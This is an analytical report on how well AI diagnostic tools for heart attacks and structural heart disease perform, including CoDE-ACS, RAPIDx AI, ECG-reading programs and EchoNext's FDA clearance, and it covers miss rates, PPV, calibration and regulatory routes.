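Doctors use "miss rate" both for the share of heart attacks they fail to spot (100% minus the sensitivity) and for the share of discharged patients who turn out to have one (100% minus the NPV). The two can differ a lot. Suppose 1,000 patients include 130 with heart attacks, and a tool clears 600 people. If three of those 600 are having heart attacks, the NPV is 99.5% but the sensitivity is only 97.7%. To reach a sensitivity of 99%, the tool could miss no more than one.

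Alley and Mahler (2015) describe the acceptable miss rate as much debated. They cite Pope and colleagues, who reported that doctors missed 2% to 4% of heart attacks and cases of unstable angina (chest pain from a narrowed artery that has not yet damaged the muscle) and thought this rate would be difficult to improve. They also cite Kline and colleagues, who calculated that a 2% risk in a discharged patient should be acceptable because at that level further testing does at least as much harm as good. The American College of Emergency Physicians accepts a 1% to 2% rate of serious heart events within 30 days.

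Many clinicians want a miss rate below 1% to 2%. In a survey published in 2021, only 148 of 509 chose that range, and most were uncomfortable discharging patients at that level of risk. Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues (2022), in *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event*, asked the same question at a conference and warned that a very low limit causes unnecessary admissions, which expose patients to infections, falls, false-positive tests and needless procedures. In the net benefit calculation, a doctor who keeps everyone with a risk above 2% accepts up to 49 unnecessary stays for each heart attack found, and one who sets the limit at 0.5% accepts up to 199.

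Developers of machine-learning tools have adopted the stricter limits. Doudesis and colleagues required an NPV of 99.5%, citing earlier analyses and an international survey of the risk physicians accept. *What is an acceptable risk of major adverse cardiac event* (Than, Herbert and colleagues, 2013) reports a survey of this kind. *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm for the early diagnosis* (Champetier, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which tests a program that reads ECGs, treats a sensitivity of 99% as the clinically desired level. These limits therefore reflect the risk doctors accept as much as any calculation of harm. They also transfer imperfectly to the tools, because the surveys cover serious heart events after discharge, while the tools predict heart attacks during the same hospital visit.

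### What it takes to prove a low miss rate

Suppose a tool clears n patients and none of them has a heart attack. The true miss rate p could still be above zero, because a short run of luck looks the same as a safe tool. The chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)^n, and the upper 95% limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

To show that fewer than 0.5% of discharged patients had a heart attack, researchers need about 600 discharged patients (3 / 0.005) with no missed heart attacks. To show a sensitivity above 99%, they need about 300 patients with heart attacks, none of them missed. Each miss increases the number of patients needed.

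| Misses observed | Discharged patients needed to show a miss rate below 0.5% | Heart attacks needed to show a sensitivity above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 300 |
| 1 | 950 | 475 |
| 2 | 1,260 | 630 |
| 5 | 2,100 | 1,050 |

Only patients who are having a heart attack count toward the 300, so researchers must enrol about 2,300 people if 13% of them are having one, and 7,500 if 4% are. A good tool can also fail a test of the minimum size. A tool with a true miss rate of 0.25%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of making 600 discharges without a miss.

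Most test sets for heart disease models are too small to show a sensitivity above 99%. The usual test on the Cleveland data has 61 patients, of whom about 28 have heart disease, so a model that found all 28 could still miss one in ten people with the disease in wider use. Large studies can also have too few cases when the event is rare. One of Champetier and colleagues' two cohorts had 5,047 patients but only 154 with STEMI. The ECG program missed none of the 154, which is enough to show a sensitivity above 98% but not above 99%.

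### CoDE-ACS: more people cleared at the first test

Doudesis and colleagues trained their tool, CoDE-ACS, on 10,038 patients from the ten Scottish hospitals. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, the estimated probability of a type 1 heart attack or a related stent problem. The score combines the exact troponin level with 12 other variables, including age, sex, hours since the pain began, kidney function, blood pressure and signs of poor blood supply on the ECG. The team compared four methods and chose XGBoost. They built separate models for patients with a normal or high first troponin, and for one blood test or two. Two clinicians independently determined each diagnosis, and a third resolved disagreements.

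A score below 3 counts as low probability and a score of 61 or more as high. The team then applied the same cut-offs to the 10,286 patients in the seven outside cohorts, where the AUC was 0.953 after one blood test.

| After the first blood test | CoDE-ACS | Fixed troponin thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Patients cleared | 61% | 27% |
| NPV | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Patients flagged as probable heart attacks | 10% | 16% |
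| PPV | 75.5% | 63.6% |
| Patients left for more tests | 29% | 57% |

CoDE-ACS also did well against two complete pathways. In 5,634 patients tested at arrival and one hour later, it left 14% undecided, compared with 29% for the European one-hour pathway. In 2,271 patients, it cleared 66% after three hours, compared with 16% for the HEART pathway, which adds points for history, ECG, age and risk factors. The NPVs were 99.7% for CoDE-ACS and 100% for HEART. Clearing far more people at the first test is a real improvement because shorter waits matter in a crowded department.

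However, CoDE-ACS missed more heart attacks than the fixed threshold. Its sensitivity after one test was 97.9%, so it wrongly cleared about 27 of the 1,299 people having heart attacks. The fixed threshold's negative predictive value implies about eight misses among the people it cleared. (The threshold's published sensitivity of 98.3% does not match that count and probably covers only the patients eligible for early clearance.) CoDE-ACS missed more because it cleared more than twice as many people, and about 0.4% of them were having heart attacks, compared with 0.3% of those cleared by the threshold.

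Among the patients CoDE-ACS clears, those nearest the cut-off have a higher risk than the average. With a stricter cut-off of 2, it would clear 50% of patients and miss about 16 heart attacks. The 11% of patients between the two cut-offs therefore include about 11 heart attacks, a rate of roughly 1%. A hospital that wants to keep the rate below 0.5% in every group it discharges should choose the stricter cut-off, which would still clear nearly twice as many patients as the fixed threshold.

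The data also do not prove that the miss rate is below 0.5%. With 27 misses among 6,265 cleared patients, the upper confidence limit is about 0.6%. If the true rate is the observed 0.43%, researchers would need more than 25,000 cleared patients to show that it is below 0.5%.

Some of the published confidence intervals are too narrow. The paper gives an interval of 97.6% to 98.2% for sensitivity, but with 1,299 heart attacks it should be about 97.0% to 98.6%. The discrepancy is larger in a US cohort of 1,571 patients, where CoDE-ACS missed one of 64 heart attacks. The paper reports a sensitivity of 98.4% with an interval of 97.7% to 98.9%, but one miss in 64 gives an interval of about 92% to nearly 100%. The published widths are about what one would get by counting every patient in the cohort instead of only those with heart attacks.

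Most of the 1,299 cases were also easy to catch. In 1,032 of them the first troponin reading was already high, so any doctor would have kept the patient. The hard cases were the 267 whose first reading was below the diagnostic limit. The tool's design makes it likely that all 27 misses came from this group, in which case CoDE-ACS missed about one in ten of them.

Doudesis and colleagues report that the low score worked about equally well in women and men, and that in every subgroup fewer than 1 in 100 cleared patients had a heart attack. The high score was less reliable in women, with a PPV of 67.5% against 78.5% in men. They want more testing in people over 65 and in those with earlier heart disease or poor kidney function. Most patients were White. The team trained the tool on one manufacturer's troponin test, so using another manufacturer's test would require retraining. The clinicians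 who made the final diagnoses also saw the troponin results and ECGs that the tool uses, which probably makes it look more accurate than it is.

Within a year, 0.3% of patients in the low group had died of cardiac causes, compared with 2.8% in the intermediate group and 4.2% in the high group. But the team scored these patients after the cohort studies had finished, and no doctor acted on the scores. How a tool is tested can affect its results. An older competing tool, the Myocardial-Ischemic-Injury-Index, was trained on 3,013 patients and tested on 7,998, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection*. Its calibration was poor when the CoDE-ACS team tried it on consecutive patients instead of selected volunteers.

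### A trial in 12 Australian hospitals

The RAPIDx AI trial tested what happens when doctors see a tool's advice. Researchers assigned whole hospitals, rather than single patients, to AI support or usual care, because a doctor who has seen the advice for one patient may treat the next one differently. The main analysis covered patients with raised troponin, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Re-engineering the Clinical Approach to Suspected Cardiac Chest Pain Assessment* (2024). The trial therefore mostly tested how doctors sort and treat people with heart-muscle damage, and did not test sending people home.

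The European Society of Cardiology's *AI to support heart attack diagnosis in the emergency department* (2024) reports that AI support did not reduce the primary outcome of cardiovascular death, heart attack or unplanned cardiovascular readmission within six months. But doctors with the tool prescribed recommended drugs more often and chose patients for angiography more appropriately, with no increase in adverse events. Among the 2,441 patients who did not have a type 1 heart attack, Medicom reports slightly fewer angiograms and artery-opening procedures with AI support, which is what a useful tool should achieve in people without a clot to treat.

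Two secondary findings look more hopeful. Healio (2024) reports signs of benefit among all emergency patients, including those without raised troponin. When researchers excluded 165 patients with STEMI, which is usually clear from the ECG, the rate of cardiovascular death or heart attack was 19% lower with the tool (95% interval 1% to 34%). This analysis was exploratory, used a different outcome from the primary one, and had a p-value of 0.048. With several such comparisons, a result this close to the usual 0.05 limit could easily be due to chance. RAPIDx AI is good evidence that decision support can change what doctors do, but so far it has only matched usual care on patient outcomes.

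### One ECG program, several kinds of heart attack

A program that reads only the ECG could give an answer within ten minutes of arrival, before the laboratory returns a troponin result. Champetier and colleagues tested one such program, the South Korean AiTiA MI, on 12,630 patients from two European cohorts, APACE and APACE-Light. Its AUC for heart attacks of any kind was 0.79 in APACE and 0.84 in APACE-Light, down from 0.91 in Korea. A single troponin test was much more accurate, with AUCs of 0.94 and 0.93. The treating doctors' judgement after 90 minutes was also more accurate than the program, with an AUC of 0.86 in APACE.

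The program's score for each patient stayed the same while the team changed the definition of the event.

| Event | AUC (APACE, APACE-Light) | Sensitivity at the rule-out threshold | Patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEMI | 0.94, 0.94 | 100%, 99.4% | 0, 3 |
| Blocked artery | 0.90, 0.91 | 99.6%, 99.4% | 1, 3 |
| Any heart attack | 0.79, 0.84 | 97.6%, 97.5% | 23, 34 |
| Heart attack without ST elevation or a blocked artery | 0.76, 0.78 | 96.6%, 96.2% | 22, 28 |
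| Type 2 heart attack | not reported | 93.3%, 92.6% | 13, 19 |

A maker could truthfully advertise an AUC of 0.94 or 0.79 for the same software, depending on the outcome it is tested against. The AUC for STEMI is higher partly because doctors define STEMI by what the ECG shows. Troponin has a similar advantage when the outcome is any heart attack, since the definition requires a change in troponin. A blocked artery is the fairest target for an ECG program because doctors can confirm it by angiography, without relying on the ECG.

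Case mix explains part of the drop in performance from Korea to Europe. Type 2 heart attacks, which often leave little trace on an ECG, made up 5% of heart attacks in the Korean data and about 20% in the European cohorts. The developers set the rule-out threshold for 99% sensitivity, but it reached about 97.5% in the European cohorts and cleared only 14% and 19% of patients. No lower threshold raised both sensitivity and NPV above 99% for heart attacks of any type. Women made up 36% of patients but 32 of the 57 missed heart attacks, although the team cautions that the numbers are small.

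Combining the ECG program with troponin raised the AUC to 0.95, which is 0.01 to 0.02 higher than troponin alone. But when the program was used as an early step, the pathway also missed the heart attacks that the program missed. In APACE, the program cleared 706 patients and missed 23 heart attacks. A troponin threshold then cleared 935 more patients and missed about one more heart attack, based on the published sensitivities. The ECG program was clearly worse at ruling out heart attacks than troponin, a cheap blood test that hospitals already use.

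### Finding a blocked artery sooner

The case for ECG programs is stronger when they flag patients who need the catheter laboratory at once. Some blocked arteries, about half according to Powerful Medical's *Detect Acute Heart Attacks with Queen of Hearts AI ECG*, do not cause the ST elevation that doctors look for. The company makes Queen of Hearts, a neural network trained on millions of ECGs to recognise a blocked artery, with angiography and blood tests as the reference standard. A doctor can photograph a paper ECG with a phone and get a result in seconds. A miss does less harm here than in a rule-out test, because patients who aren't flagged still go through the troponin pathway.

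The accuracy figures favour the software over the usual criteria. *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory*, a review, reports that an ECG model found 80.6% of blocked arteries, while the standard criteria found 32.5%. It also covers a US study of Queen of Hearts in which sensitivity was 92.0%, against 71.0% for standard triage, and false activations of the catheter laboratory fell from 41.8% to 7.9%. That study included 1,032 patients, according to PMcardio (2025), the software company's product brand. UC Davis Health led the study and was one of its three sites, according to the hospital's *New study finds AI model improves heart attack detection* (2025). AI was also better than standard pathways at detecting blocked arteries in a European study presented in March 2026, according to the European Society of Cardiology (2026).

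Several of these comparisons involve patients whom doctors already suspected of having a blocked artery, which makes false alarms seem less of a problem than they would be among everyone with chest pain. Powerful Medical's *Independent retrospective evaluation of an artificial intelligence-guided pathway* (2026) describes another UC Davis study, which compared real care in 495 activations from 2020 to 2023 with a hypothetical pathway that included the software. This design cannot show what doctors would have done with the software's advice. The figures in company summaries also need checking. Powerful Medical's *Detecting Occlusion Myocardial Infarction with an AI-Powered ECG Model* (2026) reports that the program detected 90% of blocked arteries (its sensitivity) among 474 patients, with a specificity of 93.2% and an accuracy of 89.4%. These figures are inconsistent, because accuracy is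 a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity and cannot be lower than both.

The threshold for sending someone to the catheter laboratory can also perform worse in a different group of patients. Champetier and colleagues chose a threshold for AiTiA MI at which 70% of flagged patients in APACE-Light had STEMI or a blocked artery. At the same threshold in APACE, where prevalence was lower, only 58.5% of flagged patients did, although specificity was almost the same (97.9% in APACE-Light and 97.6% in APACE).

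Regulators have accepted Queen of Hearts for this narrower task. Powerful Medical launched it in Europe as a certified device in November 2023 (*PMcardio Is the World's First Certified AI-Powered Medical Device*, 2023), and it now carries the CE mark as a Class IIb device, the second-highest risk class. In September 2026 the FDA authorised it through the De Novo route. Powerful Medical (2026) calls this the first US authorisation of an AI program that reads ECGs for acute heart attacks needing urgent review by a cardiologist. The authorisation does not cover the rest of the company's ECG platform.

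Randomised trials have begun to test whether the earlier warning helps. 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence-assisted electrocardiogram interpretation improves door-to-balloon time* summarises one in which AI-read ECGs shortened the time from a patient's arrival to the opening of the artery. DIFOCCULT-3, a trial of 6,000 patients run with the Turkish Society of Cardiology, compares care guided by ST elevation with care guided by Queen of Hearts and the search for blocked arteries. The company reports faster treatment in the AI group, but results for the main outcome, death within a year, are still to come. A smaller trial, TITAN OMI, began recruiting in August 2025 and plans to enrol 500 patients with a suspected heart attack but no typical ST elevation, the group in which an ECG program can help most.

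## EchoNext: finding structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram

ECG programs for heart attacks detect damage that is happening now. Other programs use the same recording to detect structural heart disease, which usually develops over months or years. Structural heart disease includes faults in the heart's valves, walls and chambers, such as a valve that no longer opens fully or a weakened ventricle (a lower, pumping chamber). Many of these conditions are treatable, but they often go unnoticed until symptoms appear. An echocardiogram reveals them, but it needs costly equipment and trained staff, and doctors often scan the wrong people. More than 40% of first outpatient scans find nothing clinically significant, according to *Prediction of normal echocardiograms from 12-lead electrocardiograms using deep learning* (2026).

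EchoNext, a program from NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital and Columbia University, uses ECGs to flag people who should have an echocardiogram, a much more expensive test. The FDA cleared it in June 2026 after a test on 102,219 patients, about a third of whom had structural heart disease. The disease is much rarer among people no doctor has considered scanning, so a flagged person in that group is much less likely to have it.

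### How a network learns from pairs of tests

A standard ECG records the heart for ten seconds from 12 angles, called leads. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) describes the input to EchoNext-Mini, a smaller version of EchoNext that the developers released to other researchers. Each lead supplies 250 readings a second, so one recording becomes a grid of 30,000 voltages. The network also receives seven other values: age, sex, two heart rates and three time intervals from the trace.

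EchoNext is a convolutional neural network, which works through the trace in short segments, as Physics World's *Deep-learning model outperforms cardiologists in identifying hidden heart disease* (2025) explains. The basic step slides a short list of weights, called a filter, along the voltages. With three weights, the calculation at position t is

output = w₁xₜ + w₂xₜ₊₁ + w₃xₜ₊₂

where the x values are voltages. If the weights are −1, 2 and −1, a flat stretch of 1, 1, 1 gives 0 and a small spike of 1, 3, 1 gives 4, so this filter responds to spikes. A network has many filters, and later layers apply new filters to the outputs of earlier ones, which lets them respond to the shape of a whole heartbeat. The last layer of EchoNext-Mini produces 12 probabilities, one for any structural heart disease and 11 for specific conditions.

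To train the network, researchers pair each ECG with an echocardiogram that the same patient had within the following year. The scan report supplies the correct answer y, which is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if not. A common measure of error for a predicted probability p is

error = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

If the scan showed disease, a prediction of 0.2 gives an error of 1.61, and a prediction of 0.9 gives an error of 0.11. The training program calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over hundreds of thousands of pairs. Nobody tells the network which part of the trace to examine, so it can find patterns that cardiologists do not use, but it can also learn a quirk of one hospital's machines without anyone noticing.

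EchoNext's labels come from routine reports, which sometimes leave a condition blank. The team counted these conditions as absent. They checked this rule against 50 patient charts for each condition and found at most one error in each set.

### The Mayo Clinic model and the EAGLE trial

Attia, Kapa and colleagues applied the same idea before EchoNext. In *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram* (2019), they trained a network on paired electrocardiograms and echocardiograms from 44,959 Mayo Clinic patients to detect an ejection fraction of 35% or less. The ejection fraction is the percentage of blood in the left ventricle that the heart pumps out with each beat, and it is normally above 50%. On another 52,870 patients, the network had an AUC of 0.93, a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 85.7%.

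Some of its false alarms may have been early warnings. Among patients without a weak ventricle, those the network flagged were about four times as likely to develop one later. Patients who screened positive on PRESENT-SHD, a network that reads images of ECGs, similarly had a two- to fourfold higher risk of developing a wider range of heart conditions (*Ensemble Deep Learning Algorithm for Structural Heart Disease Screening Using Electrocardiographic Images* (2025)).

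Mayo then tested the model in EAGLE, a randomised trial that Yao, Rushlow and colleagues (2021) reported in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*. They assigned 120 primary care teams either to see the model's results or to work as usual. The teams recorded ECGs from 22,641 adults without known heart failure as part of routine care.

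| | Usual care | Doctors saw the result |
|---|---|---|
| New diagnosis of low ejection fraction (50% or less) within 90 days, all patients | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| The same, among patients flagged by the model | 14.5% | 19.5% |
| Flagged patients who had an echocardiogram | 38.1% | 49.6% |

The model led to roughly one extra diagnosis for every 200 people with an ECG, and doctors ordered about as many scans overall in both groups. Half of the flagged patients whose doctor could see the flag still had no scan. EAGLE is strong evidence that such a tool finds more disease in ordinary practice, but it measured diagnoses and does not show whether those patients lived longer or stayed out of hospital.

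A model that detects a single rare condition usually has a low positive predictive value (PPV). According to *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, Ko et al. built a network for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 90%. If one person in 500 has the disease, that network would produce about 57 false positives for each true one. Combining several conditions into one flag raises the prevalence and therefore the PPV. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* describes an early example from 2022, rECHOmmend, which reached a PPV of 42% at a sensitivity of 90%. EchoNext uses the same approach, but a single score for the whole group can hide poor performance on some of the conditions.

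### What the 2025 study measured

Poterucha, Jing and colleagues (2025) presented EchoNext in *Detecting structural heart disease from electrocardiograms using AI*. They had 1,245,273 pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms from 230,318 adults, collected from 2008 to 2022. They trained the model on 796,816 of these pairs, from 149,819 patients (AJMC, *AI-Enhanced ECG Expands Access, Reduces Costs for Patients*, 2025), though news reports often describe the full set as training data. They used one pair from each remaining patient for tuning or testing. No patient appeared in more than one group, which avoids the leakage that inflated results in the heartbeat studies.

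The AUC for any structural heart disease was 0.85 on the held-back patients and 0.78 to 0.80 in other health systems. Among single conditions, it was highest for a weak right ventricle (0.91) and a weak left ventricle (0.90), and lowest for a thickened heart wall (0.77) and a leaking aortic valve (0.78). The ECG is an electrical recording, so it unsurprisingly reveals a failing muscle more readily than a slightly thick wall or a leak.

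In one part of the study, 13 cardiologists looked for structural heart disease in ECGs. They did 3,200 reviews, half without help and half with EchoNext's output.

| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoNext alone | 77% | 72.6% | 80.7% |
| Cardiologists with EchoNext | 69% | 64.7% | 72.4% |
| Cardiologists alone | 64% | not reported | not reported |

EchoNext's accuracy was 77%, and its sensitivity, the share of structural heart problems it found, was 72.6%. NewYork-Presbyterian mistakenly describes the 77% as the share found. EchoNext's accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are consistent with each other only if about 42% of the ECGs came from people with the disease. Calling every ECG normal would then have been 58% accurate, only six points below the unaided cardiologists.

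Pierre Elias, the cardiologist who led the project, has said that medical schools teach that an ECG cannot show these diseases. The test therefore compared the program with doctors attempting an unfamiliar task. In a clinic, a cardiologist also knows the patient's symptoms and history and can listen for a murmur. The result is good evidence that the ECG contains information doctors cannot see, but weaker evidence that the program would outperform a doctor deciding whom to scan. The cardiologists closed less than half of the gap when they had the program's output, so they must often have overruled it when it was right.

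### The silent run and the patients nobody scanned

The team then ran EchoNext for eight months on the ECGs of nearly 85,000 patients who had never had an echocardiogram. The patients' doctors did not know about it. EchoNext rated 9% of the patients, more than 7,500 people, as high-risk. Over the next year, 55% of these patients had their first echocardiogram for reasons unrelated to EchoNext, and about 74% of those scans showed structural heart disease.

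The 74% is a PPV for a selected group, because doctors choose to scan people who are breathless, have a murmur or look unwell. The flagged patients without a scan probably had less disease, but nobody knows how much less. If s is the share of flagged patients who had a scan, the PPV for all of them is

PPV = s × PPV(scanned) + (1 − s) × PPV(not scanned)

With s at 0.55, the first term is 0.41. If none of the flagged patients who weren't scanned had the disease, the overall PPV would be 41%. If they had it half as often as the scanned patients, it would be 57%, and if they had it equally often, 74%. Statisticians call the bias that comes from doctors choosing whom to scan verification bias. The silent run cannot measure sensitivity either, because most people with undetected disease and no flag would never have been scanned.

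NewYork-Presbyterian estimates that scanning every high-risk patient might have found about 2,000 more people with the disease. This assumes the same 74% rate among people whom doctors saw no reason to scan, so it is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. A more reliable comparison is with all patients having a first echocardiogram, among whom the disease was about half as common as among those EchoNext had flagged. Doctors had chosen to scan both groups, so the difference suggests that the score adds information to their judgement.

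### What the FDA summary reports

The clearance is based on a different study, described in a 510(k) summary that the manufacturer prepared and the FDA (2026) published. The study covers 102,219 patients from four health systems in the United States and Canada. All of them had an ECG and an echocardiogram within 30 days of each other, so this study does not have the problem of missing scans.

| Output | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | NPV |
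|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any structural heart disease | 34.8% | 73.7% | 75.2% | 61.6% | 84.6% |
| Weak left ventricle (ejection fraction below 45%) | 11.3% | 80.1% | 80.4% | 34.8% | 97.0% |
| Weak right ventricle | 3.0% | 76.8% | 82.5% | 12.1% | 99.2% |
| Aortic stenosis (a narrowed aortic valve) | 4.5% | 54.9% | 80.1% | 11.8% | 97.4% |
| Leaking valve | 16.4% | 58.2% | 83.9% | 42.2% | 91.2% |
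| Pulmonary hypertension (high pressure in the lung arteries) | 8.9% | 64.1% | 81.1% | 25.3% | 95.9% |
| Severe thickening of the left ventricle | 5.9% | 48.2% | 81.3% | 14.2% | 96.2% |

The program missed about 9,300 of the 35,548 patients with structural heart disease. Its flag for aortic stenosis missed 45% of cases, and its flag for severe thickening missed more than half. Some of these patients will still have triggered the general flag, which would lead to the same scan, but the summary does not report how many. That number matters most for aortic stenosis, because a severely narrowed valve can kill and surgeons can replace it.

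The program is not suitable for deciding who can skip a scan. Among patients it did not flag, 15.4% had structural heart disease. According to its label, the results are not intended to rule out follow-up. Researchers would like a tool that could identify patients who do not need a scan, since so many outpatient scans are normal, but it would need much higher sensitivity.

The PPV of 61.6% is lower than the 74% of the silent run, although every patient in the larger study had a scan. The threshold probably explains most of the gap. In the FDA study the program flagged about 42% of patients, whereas the silent run counted only the 9% with the highest scores. A higher threshold raises the PPV but misses more disease. The cleared product uses a much lower threshold than the silent run, so the 74% does not apply to it.

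The summary also describes the study in two incompatible ways, as a retrospective evaluation and as one whose patients were "prospectively enrolled". In a prospective study, researchers decide whom to include before they know the results, while a retrospective study uses existing records. Doctors had ordered all the tests for their own reasons, and the number of patients is very large. Both facts fit a retrospective study better.

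### The same flag at lower prevalence

The formula for the PPV has an equivalent form that separates the program from the population:

odds of disease after a flag = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

EchoNext's general flag multiplies the odds of disease by 0.737 / 0.248, or about 3. Among the FDA study's patients, the odds were 0.53 to 1 before the flag and about 1.6 to 1 after it. At a prevalence of 5%, the odds are 1 to 19, and a flag raises them to about 0.16 to 1, which is a PPV of 13.5%.

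In 1,000 people of whom 50 are ill, EchoNext would flag 37 of the ill people, miss the other 13, and also flag 236 healthy people. The FDA document gives estimates at a lower prevalence for two of the specific flags, but not for the general flag.

| Flag | Prevalence | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking valve | 16.4% (in the study) | 42.2% | 91.2% |
| | 8.2% | 24.4% | 95.7% |
| | 5.0% | 16.0% | 97.4% |
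| Pulmonary hypertension | 8.9% (in the study) | 25.3% | 95.9% |
| | 4.3% | 13.2% | 98.0% |
| | 3.0% | 9.5% | 98.6% |

These estimates assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. As with the Cleveland models, sensitivity would probably fall among people without symptoms. Specificity might rise, because healthy people in the general population have fewer other heart problems than patients referred for a scan. The PPV could therefore rise or fall, and only a study that scans people regardless of their symptoms can show which.

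A PPV of 13.5% may be good enough. An echocardiogram is painless and uses no radiation, so a doctor may well accept six false alarms to find one person with a treatable disease. In net benefit terms, the tool is worth using at this prevalence if the doctor would order a scan for a risk of 13.5% or less. But the echocardiography clinic would have to scan 27 of every 100 people who had an ECG.

Viz HCM, the program for thickened heart muscle, has almost the same PPV, 13.7%, at its expected prevalence of 0.2%. But with a specificity of 99.1%, its positive result multiplies the odds of disease by about 79, and it would flag only about one person in 100.

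### What "substantially equivalent" required

EchoNext reached the market by comparison with Viz HCM, for which the FDA had created a new category, "cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software" (21 CFR 870.2380). Programs in this category suggest that a person may have a heart condition and needs further tests, but they do not make diagnoses. To join the category through the 510(k) route, a manufacturer must show that its product has the same intended use as the earlier one and that any technical differences raise no new questions about safety or effectiveness.

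The rules for this category, called special controls, require three outside test sites, justified performance goals, and results for each site, each type of ECG equipment and relevant demographic groups. The manufacturer must also test whether users might misread the output, state the expected minimum performance in the labelling, and warn doctors not to rule out disease just because the tool raises no flag. EchoNext's user test had 15 participants and found no errors.

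Because the FDA sets no minimum accuracy, the manufacturer chose its own sensitivity and specificity targets for each output before the test. The summary reports that EchoNext met all of them but does not list them. The results imply that the target for detecting severe thickening was at most 48.2% and the target for aortic stenosis at most 54.9%. A reader cannot tell whether the company set the targets on clinical grounds or a little below the performance it expected.

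The comparison with Viz HCM covers input type, patient age, regulation and output type, but not performance, where the two programs differ most. EchoNext wrongly flags 24.8% of people without the disease it looks for, and Viz HCM 0.9%. When the FDA approved the new category for Viz HCM, the earlier program, it cited the high specificity in its reasoning about risk. EchoNext's specificity doesn't provide the same reassurance, although its conditions are more common, so it needs less specificity to give a useful PPV.

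EchoNext also has a broader scope than the regulation describes, which is software that identifies "a single condition". Its main output is structural heart disease, followed by up to six specific forms. The FDA accepted the manufacturer's position that this does not raise different questions of safety. The FDA may be right about the follow-up scan, since one echocardiogram checks for all six forms. But a general flag for a third of the patients seems quite different from a flag for one rare disease.

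NewYork-Presbyterian (2026) announced the decision as an "FDA approval", but that term applies to premarket approval, a stricter route that EchoNext did not take. In its letter, the FDA says only that the company may market EchoNext because it is substantially equivalent to an existing device.

### How this compares with other cleared heart software

By the usual standards of the field, EchoNext's evidence is good. Of the 691 public summaries Lin and colleagues reviewed, only 323 gave a sample size, with a median of 300 patients, and only 31 described patients' demographic characteristics. Of the 305 that explained how the data were collected, 252 used retrospective data. EchoNext's summary covers over 300 times the median number of patients and reports their ages and ethnic groups and the PPV of every output.

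*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* points out that 510(k) clearance does not require a prospective test in people. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in their 2026 count that this route lets gaps in evidence pass from one device to the next, because each new product needs to match only an earlier one. The maker of Viz HCM had to show the device's benefits and risks without relying on an earlier device, whereas EchoNext had to match Viz HCM. Another company can now name EchoNext, which has a specificity of 75%, as the device to match.

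In the same count, only three devices had trials of outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. Neither the 2025 study nor the FDA test of EchoNext measured any of these outcomes.

### Age, ethnicity and the ECG machine

According to the FDA summary, EchoNext met its targets in every subgroup, including those defined by age, sex, ethnicity, other illnesses and ECG machine maker, but the summary gives no figures for any of them. The patients were 41.4% White, 17.4% Asian, 10.8% Hispanic and 6.1% Black, with about a quarter unclassified. Even the smallest of these groups had more than 6,000 people, enough for precise estimates.

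A tool with "consistent performance" can still vary between hospitals and patient groups. In the FDA's document on Viz HCM, sensitivity was 73.9% and 70.1% at two Boston hospitals but 57.5% at a third in Salem, and 75.0% in men but 61.2% in women. The numbers of patients were small, so chance may explain part of the spread, but the lower sensitivity in Salem would still matter to doctors there.

The best independent evidence on subgroups comes from Otabor and colleagues, who applied EchoNext-Mini, unchanged, to 45,878 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The AUC was 0.790, compared with 0.820 on the developers' test patients. The developers trained this version on a released set of 100,000 ECGs from a single medical centre, so its results are only a guide to how the cleared product performs.

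| Patients | Number | Prevalence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 19,492 | 31.7% | 0.773 |
| 65 to 79 | 15,360 | 50.9% | 0.751 |
| 80 and over | 11,026 | 69.5% | 0.732 |
| White | 31,775 | 48.3% | 0.786 |
| Black | 6,053 | 47.9% | 0.802 |
| Hispanic | 2,116 | 37.9% | 0.778 |
| Asian | 1,486 | 38.4% | 0.806 |

The differences between ethnic groups are small and do not favour White patients, but age matters more. All three age groups have a lower AUC than the whole population, because a wide age range raises the AUC, as it does for risk scores. The model receives the patient's age, which a doctor already knows. It is least able to distinguish people with structural disease from those without it among the over-80s, seven in ten of whom have some structural disease.

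How well EchoNext transferred varied by condition. Its AUC fell from 0.859 to 0.783 for aortic stenosis and from 0.734 to 0.679 for a thickened heart wall, but stayed at 0.806 for a leaking mitral valve.

The probabilities for single conditions were far too high, even on the developers' own test patients. The average predicted risk of aortic stenosis in Boston was 40%, and 5% of patients had it. The network seems to have learned as though each condition were present in half of all patients. Otabor and colleagues corrected this by shifting every score by a constant that depends on π, the prevalence in the training data:

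corrected log-odds = raw log-odds + ln(π / (1 − π))

If π is 5%, the constant is −2.94, so a raw score of 50% becomes a risk of 5%, and a raw score of 80% becomes 17%. Adding the constant doesn't change the ranking or the AUC. EchoNext's cleared version shows doctors a yes-or-no flag, so the miscalibration mainly affects hospitals and researchers who use the free model directly. The score for structural heart disease as a whole was well calibrated without correction.

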